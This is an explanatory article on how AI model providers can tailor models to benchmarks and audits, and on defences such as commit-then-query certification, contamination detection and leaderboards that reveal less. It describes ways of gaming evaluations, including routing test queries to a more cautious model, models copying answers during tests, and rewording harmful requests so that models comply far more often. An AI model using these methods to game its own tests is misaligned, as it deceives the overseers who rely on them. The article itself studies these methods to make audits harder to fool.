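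They examined nine published certification schemes to find out how common the problem is, and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. In three of the six, the provider supplies the data the proof depends on. The other three are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public data set, an option their designers mention. Of the three schemes that hold up, two keep checking the model's answers to users after deployment, and the third makes the provider commit to its model before the client reveals the test data.

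Luck and colleagues stress that the six schemes are not technically wrong, since each proves what it sets out to prove. Some designers state the missing condition explicitly. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes a way to certify that a model generalises to new data. It assumes authenticated data that the provider cannot replace or modify, and it places forged data sets outside its threat model.

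### Fix the model, then draw the queries

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose changes the order of events:

1. The provider finishes its model and sends the auditor a commitment to it.
2. The auditor draws n queries at random from D and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on these queries.

The provider still sees the queries, but only when it can no longer change the model. The queries must also be drawn independently of the model and its training data, and announcing them late does not ensure this alone. If the auditor waits for the commitment and then picks 1,000 questions from a public benchmark, the provider may already have trained on the whole benchmark. The source D is then the benchmark itself, and a pass certifies nothing about questions outside it.

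Luck and colleagues require four things of a secure protocol. An honest provider with a good model should almost always pass, which they call completeness. The provider must not be able to change the model after committing to it, and the auditor must learn nothing about the model except that it meets the standard. Finally, a provider should almost never pass unless it has committed to a model that meets a slightly looser standard, written F̃. This requirement is called relaxed knowledge soundness. The looser standard is needed because no finite sample can separate a model just inside the limit from one just outside it.

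Their Theorem 3 reduces all this to two error rates. Suppose that, for every possible model, the test on n random queries satisfies

Pr( fail ) ≤ p_fnr if F(h) = 1

Pr( pass ) ≤ p_fpr if F̃(h) = 0.

An honest provider with a good model then fails with probability at most p_fnr. A provider whose model misses even the looser standard passes with probability at most about κ + p_fpr, where κ is the tiny chance of cheating the proof system. This bound holds for any efficient strategy, including manipulating training data and setting weights by hand.

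If a commitment could fit only one model, the proof of the last part would be short, because the model would be fixed before the queries were drawn and its chance of passing would be at most p_fpr. Practical commitments do fit other models, although finding one is infeasible. Luck and colleagues therefore imagine rerunning the provider from just after it commits, with newly drawn queries. If the provider uses the same model again, that model has been tested on queries drawn independently of it. If it uses a different one, it has found two models that fit one commitment, which the binding property rules out in practice.

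For accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality, the sampling bound from the first section, limits the audit's error rates. Let t be the highest error rate the auditor wants to accept and δ a margin. The audit passes a model whose observed error is at most t + δ, and the looser standard is a true error of at most t + 2δ. Both p_fnr and p_fpr are then at most 2 · exp(−2nδ²), where n is the number of queries. With 10,000 queries and a margin of 2 percentage points, this bound is less than 0.1%. If t is 5%, the audit allows up to 700 wrong answers. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less will almost certainly pass, and one above 9% will almost certainly fail. A model in between could pass or fail.

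Fairness audits need more data because the auditor must estimate a rate for each of two groups. For demographic parity, the guaranteed limit is t + 4δ, and the size of the smaller group determines the error rate. If that group makes up a tenth of the population, a simple random sample needs about 100,000 people to include 10,000 of its members.

Under this protocol, bad models pass at the same low rate whether or not their providers try to tailor them, so a pass is still good evidence even if every dishonest provider tries. The theorem assumes that the auditor follows the rules. If the auditor leaks the queries before the commitment, providers can again tailor their models to them. The protocol also covers only properties that show up in a model's answers. One of the six vulnerable schemes certifies differential privacy, a limit on how much any one person's record can influence a model. A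 provider can weaken that protection through its choice of training data without seeing any test queries, and Luck and colleagues leave a remedy for future work.

### When a provider may try again

The theorem bounds the chance of a false pass in one run of the protocol. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing, and the auditor draws new queries for every attempt. If the provider may try k times and needs to pass only once, its chance of a certificate is

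1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

For 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The bad model is therefore more likely than not to be certified, even though the provider commits first and the auditor draws independent queries every time. The overall chance is the same if the provider submits 20 different bad models, each with a 5% chance of passing. With the stricter test of 10,000 queries, the chance is at most about 1.3% after 20 attempts, but it could still reach 49% after 1,000.

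If the auditor fixes the number of attempts in advance, a modest increase in the size of each test solves the problem. To keep the total chance of a false pass below d over k attempts, each attempt must have a false-pass rate of at most d/k. By Hoeffding's inequality, this requires

n = ln(2k/d) / (2δ²)

queries per attempt. For a total risk of 5% and a margin of 2 points, a single attempt needs about 4,600 queries. If the provider has 20 attempts, each needs about 8,400, so the auditor may have to supply 167,000 queries altogether.

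Often nobody knows how many attempts there will be. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, notes that repeated testing is a worse problem when the number of audits is not known beforehand and may depend on earlier results. An auditor can still limit the total risk by allowing half of it on the first attempt, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on, since these shares never add up to more than the whole. Later attempts then need larger tests. In the same example, the test grows from about 5,500 queries for the first attempt to 21,900 for the twentieth.

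None of this works unless the auditor counts every attempt. By the third step of the protocol, the provider has seen the queries and can work out whether its model will pass. If it can then withdraw without a record, it can discard its failures and keep trying. The scheme that reveals the test data only after the commitment deals with this by taking a deposit, which the provider loses if it refuses to complete the proof. An auditor could also enter each commitment in a public register before sending any queries, and count a withdrawal as a failure. The register would have to cover all auditors, or a provider could take a rejected model to another auditor. Practice tests on the provider's own data do not need to count, because they cannot reveal which queries the auditor will draw later.

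Leaving the draw to a computer program can make uncounted attempts much easier. Song's system for proving chatbot answers checks random samples of the computation. In its public mode, a formula derives the samples from the provider's own commitments, so the provider can repeat the draw in private until it gets a convenient result. Song aims to keep the total chance of a false acceptance below one in a trillion even after 2⁶⁴ tries (about 18 billion billion), which takes 315 samples per answer.

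A benchmark audit would have the same weakness if a public formula turned the commitment into a list of test queries. The provider could commit to the same model repeatedly, with different random strings, until the formula produced an easy list. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the queries with randomness that nobody knew when the provider made its commitment.

### Updates and the supply of new queries

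A commitment applies to one exact model. If the provider changes a single weight, the certificate is no longer valid, even if the change improves the model. This is inconvenient for companies that update their models often, but the auditor has to test again to know whether an update fixed a fault or introduced one.

Much can also change without any new training. Song lists several ways for a provider to save money without changing the model's name, such as storing the weights less precisely, shortening the text that the model takes into account, or reducing its reasoning budget. The provider can also change the hidden instructions it adds to each request. A fingerprint of the weights would not reveal a change in these instructions or the reasoning budget, so Song's commitment covers the whole configuration, including the rule for choosing each token.

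Even so, Song's default settings let a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer. Reducing this tolerance to a tenth would take 2,073 samples per answer and about 6.6 times as much work to prove. Unless an auditor accounts for this tolerance when certifying the system, users may receive something noticeably different from the model that passed.

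Each new version of the model needs new queries, because the provider saw the old ones during the last audit. With monthly updates and 10,000 queries per audit, the auditor needs 120,000 queries a year. These can easily cost more than the cryptography. If an expert spends five minutes writing and checking each query, 10,000 of them take more than 800 hours of work, while the proofs cost about $640 at Sable's price.

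For small updates, an auditor could avoid most of the expert work. If the old model is wrong on a share e of queries, and the new one gives a different answer on a share c, the new model is wrong on at most e + c. The auditor can estimate c by comparing the two models' answers to new queries, without knowing the correct answers. For example, if the old model's error rate is certified to be at most 9% and the update changes at most 1% of answers, the new model's error rate is at most 10%. This works for multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, but not for long replies, which can differ in wording and be equally good. The provider also has to commit to the new version before the auditor draws the queries for the comparison.

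Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data regularly, using further cryptography to hide the queries from the provider during the audit, or auditing the model continuously on its users' own queries. Users' queries are new, need no separate collection, and come from the population that the auditor cares about. But somebody still has to judge the answers if the audit concerns accuracy, and users start relying on the model before the audit has produced any evidence. FairProof, one of the schemes that resisted the attack, issues a separate fairness certificate for each customer's case and gives no guarantee before deployment.

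## How is tailoring detected, and what has been found?

Most published scores come from public benchmarks, without a commitment or fresh queries, so anyone who suspects tailoring has to look for traces of it afterwards. Investigators have searched training data, prompted models to reproduce the test, written new versions of old tests and reworded the questions.

Detection methods usually find exposure to the test, which leaves open whether anyone intended it. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) distinguishes providers by how they treat test questions in their training data. Some actively remove them, negligent providers take no effective precautions, and malicious providers add them on purpose, sometimes while also trying to avoid detection. A negligent provider's model may have learned the test just as well as a malicious provider's, so telling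 the two apart requires evidence of how the questions got into the data.

### Searching the training data

If the training data are public, anyone can search them for test questions. Few providers publish their data, but the German research consortium behind Soofi S, an open language model for German and English, did so in July 2026. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every source of the model's roughly 27 trillion training tokens, and all but one of the sources are publicly available.

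The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that outside readers soon found rephrased test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, in Soofi S's training data. They included questions from GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually quote, in both English and machine-translated German. On 24 July, 11 days after covering the release, The Decoder reported that the consortium had confirmed the finding in a revised technical report.

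The questions came from a collection called QA-base. Many benchmarks have separate training and test questions, and the developers meant QA-base to contain only rephrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, so that the model would learn the usual test formats. But GPQA has only test questions, and on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, they all carry the default label "train". The consortium's software selected questions by label, so GPQA test questions ended up in QA-base.

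The evidence suggests this was an accident. A full check of QA-base found that three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, had entered the dataset the same way. The consortium did not use any of them to evaluate Soofi S, so a provider trying to inflate its scores would have gained nothing by adding them. Such a provider would also have had little reason to publish the data.

However, the consortium deliberately trained on rephrased practice questions. Droste and colleagues compare this with the data used for two other models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. It can be tailoring in the sense used here, though few people would call it cheating, since practice questions are meant to be used this way. A model that has practised the format of 25 benchmarks may improve more on those benchmarks than on the questions users ask.

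During training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, which is 22 more correct answers out of 198. Nobody can say how many of the 22 were due to the leak, because the consortium did not train a second model without the leaked questions. Droste and colleagues attribute the model's strong result mainly to the reasoning material in the later part of training. QA-base was part of the same phase, so an improvement at about that time would fit either explanation.

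Soofi S leads Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. On five other tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-STEM, MMLU-Pro, BBH, AGIEval and ARC-Challenge), it ranges from 0.2 points behind to 1.8 points ahead. A large effect from the leak could explain this pattern. But Soofi S also leads by 15.4 points on Minerva-500, a set of competition mathematics problems for which the consortium reported no leak. Different training data can evidently produce big differences on single tests without any leaked questions.

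The developers had not noticed anything unusual during training, because the GPQA score rose gradually, like the scores on other tests. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data in the later phase, and GPQA was only part of that dataset. A search for exact copies of the test questions could also have missed the rephrased and translated versions.

In response, the consortium removed GPQA from its evaluation and recalculated the averages for all 16 models. It says the ranking did not change. Its software now compares the training data with the test questions instead of relying on labels.

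Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer research institute IAIS, one of the project's advisers, argues that the incident shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the fault only because the data were public. A provider with secret training data could have made the same mistake and kept its GPQA score. According to The Decoder, the AI company Ellamind also confirmed the model's results on test data that it had withheld from training. That is better evidence than a public benchmark, but Ellamind is a member of the consortium and helped build the model.

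### Asking the model to recall the test

Even if the training data are secret, an investigator can test what the model has memorized. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability. The benchmark contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model is given a description of a real bug and the code from before it was fixed, and writes its own fix. Automated tests that the model cannot see then check whether the fix works. The tasks and the original programmers' fixes are public.

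On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same. Its reasons were that many of the tests were faulty and that models had seen some of the answers.

OpenAI looked for faulty tests in 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a detail that the task description did not mention, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the description left out.

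The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI chose to audit. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. The faults by themselves are not evidence of leaked answers, because they lower the scores of models that have not seen the answers, whereas leaks raise scores.

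Faulty tests can still help expose a leak, because a model that meets an unstated requirement must have guessed it or learned it somewhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task involved Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that its description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark.

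OpenAI then looked for leaks systematically by having its model GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and original repair, and let it vary its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked whether GPT-5's questions had given the answer away. OpenAI's staff manually reviewed the examples they published.

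All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, supplied details from the description and the exact code change.

These examples prove exposure, but OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks on which each model succeeded, so the extent of the problem is unknown. They are also weak evidence of intent, because a model can learn a famous project's repairs from the project itself, and developers commonly train on open-source code. Even Gemini's answer does not prove that it had seen the benchmark, because the identification number includes the number of the original change in the project's public records.

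OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much a model was exposed to it during training. The company reported evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it did not estimate how many points this adds to a score. The effect on the score doesn't depend on the provider's intentions, so answers the model picked up accidentally would mislead someone choosing a programming assistant just as much as answers it was deliberately trained on.

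Recall tests can also miss exposure. A model that recites a repair has seen it, but one that fails to recite it may still have learned enough from it to solve the task more easily, or its provider may have trained it to refuse such requests.

### Writing a new version of the test

An investigator can also check for tailoring by writing new questions in the style of an old test and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. A model that learned the old questions should do worse on the new ones. The best-known example is GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K, a public benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares many models on both benchmarks, using the same prompt and scoring method.

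Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model, had the largest drop in accuracy, falling 8.0 points from 43.7% on the old questions to 35.7% on the new ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%, and Google's Gemma 7B from 51.9% to 47.6%.

Such a gap has three possible components:

score on old questions − score on new questions = benefit from leaks + extra difficulty of the new questions + chance

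Here the benefit from leaks is the number of points a model gains from having seen the old questions. The extra difficulty is how many fewer points the same model would score on the new questions than on the old ones if it had seen neither set.

Chance is the easiest of the three to assess. Each set has more than 1,200 questions, and Yi's gap is about four times the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. Gemma's is only 2.2 times. A gap at least that large in either direction would occur in about 3% of comparisons even if the model were equally good at both sets. An investigator who tests dozens of models should therefore expect to find one or two such gaps by chance.

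Difficulty is a bigger problem. If the new questions require one more step of arithmetic on average, every model will do worse on them, including models that never saw the old test. People writing the new test can try to match the difficulty of the old one, for example by comparing how well people do on both, but a small mismatch may remain. Differences in how much models' scores drop are more informative. If one model drops by 8 points and a model of similar ability does not drop, harder questions are an unlikely explanation. But if all the models had learned the old test equally well, they would all drop by the same amount, just as they would if the new test were harder.

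The results for Soofi S allow a rougher comparison among newer models. Droste and colleagues tested Soofi S and its competitors on HumanEval, an old and well-known set of programming problems, and on LBPP, a newer set designed with contamination in mind. LBPP does not closely match HumanEval, so differences in difficulty matter even more here.

| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
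| Soofi S | 73.8% | 31.0% | 42.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.2% | 22.4% | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 67.1% | 32.4% | 34.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 72.2% | 38.1% | 34.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60.9% | 27.0% | 33.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 63.0% | 32.1% | 30.9 |

Every model drops by more than 30 points from HumanEval to LBPP. The problems in LBPP are harder, so the drop alone is not evidence of leaks. Soofi S comes first on HumanEval but fourth on LBPP, and it drops 8.7 points more than Nemotron, which has the same architecture. Its training data may have contained more material resembling HumanEval, or it may do worse on hard problems. Each set has fewer than 200 problems, so the difference could also be due to chance.

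Programming tests are a second example of why a gap in scores should be read cautiously. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. When it questioned models, it had found fewer and milder leaks from SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes the newer benchmark as more difficult. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, compared with 500 in Python alone. Leading models at first solved only 23.3% of the public tasks, far below their scores on the older benchmark. Because the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, that gap could not show how much of the older scores was due to leaks.

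Eight months later the best score had reached 80.3%. By then, OpenAI doubted this benchmark too. Its July 2026 *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation. An automatic filter had first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human software engineers, five for each task, put the number at 249.

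The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 of the tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It could have done so without having seen the answers, because some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. Those models found the answers during the test, so clean training data would not have prevented the copying.

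### Rewording the questions

An investigator can also reword each question without changing its substance. This is particularly useful for safety tests, where a model should respond to what a request would achieve rather than how alarming it sounds.

AdvBench and HarmBench are public collections of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that both rely heavily on words that signal bad intentions, such as "steal", and that people with real bad intentions would rarely be so open about them. The researchers, who work at the data company Labelbox, removed these words while aiming to preserve each request's purpose and details. They then compared how often ten models gave a harmful answer to the original and reworded requests. A language model judged whether each answer was both unsafe and of practical use. They also tried the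 procedure on StrongREJECT, a third collection that they had not used to develop it.

| Collection | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

These are averages over the ten models, which included Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A customer who saw only the original AdvBench results would conclude that the models almost always refuse harmful requests. But the models usually complied with the same requests when the trigger words were removed.

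Chance is an implausible explanation for such a large change, but the result depends on two assumptions. The reworded requests must be as harmful as the originals, or some of the answers would not be real failures. The language model that assessed the answers must also identify harmful ones reliably. Even if it had wrongly labelled a quarter of the answers to the reworded AdvBench requests as harmful, the rate would still be about 66%.

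The study does not show that any provider trained on these collections or meant to deceive. Providers teach their models to refuse harmful requests using examples, and the people who write them may naturally use alarming words. A model can then learn to react to the words instead of the harm. Golchin and Wetter present evidence that similar trigger words also affect providers' internal safety tests and training methods. If so, a provider's own tests could mislead it, and new test requests in the same style would not reveal the problem.

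More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are also nearly identical to at least one other, by the researchers' measure of similarity. With a looser threshold for similarity, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K. A model that has learned to refuse one request therefore gets credit for it several times. The sampling formula from the first section would overstate the score's precision, because it assumes that the queries are independent draws.

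Rewording studies rely on software, and their mistakes can go unnoticed in the results. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds of mistake they made while testing how two open models responded to edited questions from five safety benchmarks. In one case, their program changed the labels of the answer options but didn't pass the changes to the code that prompted the models, so every "edited" question on two benchmarks was identical to the original.

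Other mistakes were in the scoring. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the program could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests for stereotypes, the program treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a score of 99% that appeared to show excellent fairness meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype. In fixing an earlier error, the researchers introduced another that made the measured effect of rewording exactly zero on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language. They noticed it only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

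Their fourth kind of mistake was to calculate margins of error as if the original and edited questions were unrelated, which can make the margins far too wide. The fifth was to interpret every benchmark the same way. If changing the ethnic group in a question does not change a model's answer, this may indicate fairness on one test and a failure to understand the question on another.

Li and colleagues used only 200 questions from each benchmark and do not claim that the mistakes they describe are common elsewhere. They did not examine Golchin and Wetter's study, and some of the mistakes could not explain its results. For example, if the reworded requests had never reached the models, the rate of harmful answers would have stayed about the same. A faulty judge is a more serious possibility. Undelivered edits are a greater danger for an auditor who finds no difference after rewording, because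 they produce the same stable scores as an untailored model would.

### What a clean result is worth

Researchers have also developed automatic contamination detectors, which estimate whether a model was trained on a particular question. Many measure how much probability the model assigns to the wording of a question or answer. If that probability is much higher than for similar new material, the model may have been trained on that text.

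Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten such detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated by training them on half of the questions from six benchmarks. The detectors had to distinguish these questions from the other half. The usual measure of success is the probability that a detector gives a seen question a higher suspicion score than an unseen one. This is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for random guessing.

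In one experiment, researchers contaminated four advanced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The models' average scores rose by between 2.7 and 11.8 points, but most detectors remained close to 50%. The contaminated models had also become more confident about the unseen questions, so confidence no longer distinguished these from the seen ones. In another experiment, the contamination happened at an earlier stage, and the best detector initially reached 89%. Further training weakened the traces of contamination, but much of the score increase remained.

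Rephrased test questions cause similar difficulties. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* found in 2024 that training on them could evade every detector then available. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes a detector for rephrased questions and notes that they can also enter training data by accident. For example, online discussions may restate benchmark questions, or a provider may train on another model's text that closely resembles them. Even a detector that recognised every rephrased question could not distinguish such accidents from deliberate cheating.

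Some forms of tailoring need no contaminated training data. A provider that recognises test queries and sends them to a more cautious model, as described in the first section, could pass a search of its training data for test questions. New or reworded questions would reveal this tailoring only if the provider's software failed to recognise them as part of a test.

The value of a clean result to an auditor therefore depends on how careful the dishonest providers are. Suppose that 40 of 100 models are tailored, and that a detector wrongly flags 5% of the other 60. If it catches 80% of the tailored models, it flags 35 models, of which 32 (91%) are tailored. A clean result is reassuring in this case, because only 8 of the 65 models that receive one (12%) are tailored.

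Now suppose the 40 providers hide their tailoring so well that the detector flags their models no more often than the others. It then gives a clean result to 38 tailored models and 57 untailored ones, so 40% of the clean models are tailored, the same share as before the test. To tell which of the two cases applies, the auditor would need to know how often the detector misses tailoring that providers try to hide. Experiments with deliberately contaminated models can measure this for known methods of evasion, but not for methods that only the provider knows.

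## Does a held-out test set solve the problem if it is used again and again?

Because detection after the fact is unreliable, an auditor may prefer a held-out set, which it keeps secret from the start and reuses for many tests. This keeps a provider from preparing for its first test. But the provider learns at least its score from each test, and often the queries, and can use that information to build its next model.

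### What a score gives away

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, usually gives contestants the test questions but not the answers. Contestants submit lists of answers and see each list's score. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant could submit any list, then change the first answer and submit again. The score would rise if the new answer was right and fall if the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the contestant would know every answer after about 10,000 submissions without having learned anything about the subject.

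Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that recovers less but needs far fewer submissions:

1. Write k lists of random answers.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Discard the lists that score below 50%.
4. Answer each question the way most of the remaining lists do.

A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 0.5 points on 10,000 questions. The lists that survive step 3 were slightly lucky and average about 50.4%. Their mistakes are largely independent, so a majority vote combines their small advantages. With 400 submissions, about 200 lists survive, and their majority vote scores about 54.5%. The gain of 4.5 points is nine times the standard error, but the same method would get only half the answers right on new questions.

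In general, the gain from this attack grows in proportion to

√(k/n)

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. With k = 400 and n = 10,000, the square root is 0.2, and the attack gains a little under a quarter of that. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give √(k/n) as the worst case for any yes-or-no test, up to a constant factor. A cleverer strategy can therefore improve the constant but not the rate of growth.

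Making many submissions would do little harm if the contestant had to choose them all in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single model's score on 10,000 questions has a margin of error of 1.4 points at 95% confidence. For the margin to hold for 400 fixed models at once, it only has to widen to 2.2 points. But if the contestant builds a 401st submission from the first 400 scores, the margin has to hold for every submission those scores could have led to, one for each possible sequence of scores. Each score can take 10,001 values, so there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ sequences, and the margin grows to 43 points.

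Feldman and colleagues point out that attacks of this type do not require access to the test questions. A provider can submit a series of models, each of which uses a different rule to turn the text of any question into an arbitrary but repeatable yes or no. Its final model takes a majority vote of the rules that scored well.

Real providers start with good models, which limits what they can gain. If a model confidently and correctly answers 8,000 of the 10,000 questions, the provider only needs to vary its answers to the other 2,000. With 400 submissions, it would gain about 10 points on those, or 2 points overall. The size of the test matters more. On a test of 500 questions that the provider can only guess at, 50 submissions are enough to gain about 7 points. Publishing the result for each question reveals far more than publishing a total, because a single submission to a yes-or-no test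 is then enough to learn every answer.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that publishes a new model's score only if it beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, for example 5 points. The Ladder rounds the published score to the nearest multiple of the step. If the model doesn't beat the record by more than the step, the Ladder shows the old record again, and the contestant learns only that the new model was not clearly better.

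The proof bounds how much a contestant could have learned from the leaderboard. With a step of 5 points, the record can rise only about 20 times, no matter how many models the contestant submits. A list of when the record rose, and to what, therefore contains everything the leaderboard has revealed. For 400 submissions there are at most about 10⁹⁹ such lists, compared with 10¹⁶⁰⁰ sequences of exact scores. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to one possible model for each list gives a margin of about 11 points, and the step adds another 5. With 95% confidence, the record is within 16 points of the best submitted model's true rate.

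With 40,000 submissions, the margin grows only to 18 points, whereas an ordinary leaderboard would have given away every answer by then. If the auditor chooses the step well, the error is at most of order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

so the number of submissions matters only through its logarithm. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even for models chosen in advance.

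A margin of 16 points is too wide for most certificates, but in practice the Ladder does better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on a test with 4,000 secret labels, using a version of the Ladder that replaces the fixed step with a rough test of statistical significance. They adapted the attack to the Ladder by keeping only the lists that had raised the record. The ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error was no larger than one would expect by chance from the best of k random lists.

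The Ladder has two drawbacks for an auditor. It reports no score for a model that fails to beat the record, so it cannot certify a rate for that model. Its simplest version also keeps a separate record for each team and assumes that nobody enters under several names. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so an auditor would need about ten times as many questions if a provider had ten accounts. Blum and Hardt offer a more cautious version that keeps one record for each place in the ranking and does not need this assumption.

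The reusable holdout is a more general method. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed it for analysts who have their own training data and want to check results against secret data. For each result, such as a model's accuracy, their algorithm compares the average on the training data with the average on the secret data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, the algorithm returns the training average. If they differ by more, it returns the secret average with random noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops answering. The threshold is slightly random too, so that no single secret item has much influence on what the analyst sees.

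An auditor could apply this to a provider's claims. The provider states a score it measured on its own data, and the auditor either confirms it or returns a noisy correction. Confirming an honest claim barely reduces the secret set's usefulness for later checks, because the provider learns only what it already believed. Under the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the secret set, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size.

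Dwork and colleagues tested the method on an analyst who was not trying to cheat and built a model in a common way. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 secret cases, each with 10,000 measurements and a random label, so no model could be more than 50% accurate. The analyst looked for measurements that seemed to predict the label in the training data, kept those that also did so in the secret data, and combined the best 500. When measured on the ordinary secret set, the model's accuracy appeared to be over 63%. With the reusable holdout, the measured accuracy was within about 4 points of the truth. In a second experiment, 20 of the measurements did carry information about the label, and the analyst still found a good model using the reusable holdout.

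The settings in these experiments were looser than the proof requires. With the theorem's constants, keeping 400 checks accurate to within 5 points at 95% confidence would take more than six million secret items, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge they did not intend the proven values for direct use. An auditor who uses the practical settings gets protection against the kinds of overfitting researchers have simulated, but not a certificate with a stated error probability.

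### Questions with many possible answers

Random guessing is less informative when a question has more than two possible answers. Feldman and colleagues prove that with m equally likely answers, and as long as k is not too large, the gain from k submissions is at most of order

√( k · log n / (m · n) )

so a provider needs roughly m times as many submissions for the same gain. Their own attack is weaker than this limit and gains only in proportion to √(k/n)/m. They suspect that no similar attack can do much better, in which case many possible answers would protect a test even more than the theorem shows.

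The researchers tried to inflate a model's score on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark whose test set has 50,000 images in 1,000 categories. They started with a standard model that was right about 75% of the time. They concentrated on the images the model was least sure of and chose only between its top two guesses, which turned the problem back into a yes-or-no test. With 5,000 submissions, the best attack gained about 3 percentage points. The majority-vote attack would gain about 7 points on a yes-or-no test of the same size where the provider could only guess.

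The protection therefore depends on how many answers remain plausible, not on how many the format allows. A multiple-choice test with four options offers little protection. An open mathematics problem has infinitely many possible answers, but a provider whose models keep producing the same two candidates only needs to learn which one is right. Even a 3-point gain can change the order at the top of a leaderboard.

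### Why researchers have rarely overfitted their tests

ImageNet has remained useful for comparing models, although in theory reuse should have made its test set unreliable long ago. Feldman and colleagues note that researchers have reported hundreds of results on the test set and probably checked it thousands of times while developing their models. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images from the same source by the same procedure. Feldman and colleagues report that the best models transferred to the new images "rather gracefully". Scores fell, but the ranking held up much better. If reuse of the old test had produced the progress, the later models should have lost their lead on the new images, because their developers had the most feedback to exploit.

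Competitions have produced similar results. Kaggle splits its test data in two, shows scores on one part during the contest and uses the other part for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt examined a contest on judging the quality of photographs, with 200 teams and 1,785 scored submissions. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the part with visible scores than on the hidden part, whereas overfitting would have made them do better, and the difference was within normal variation. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues later compared the two scores across many Kaggle competitions and also found little overfitting.

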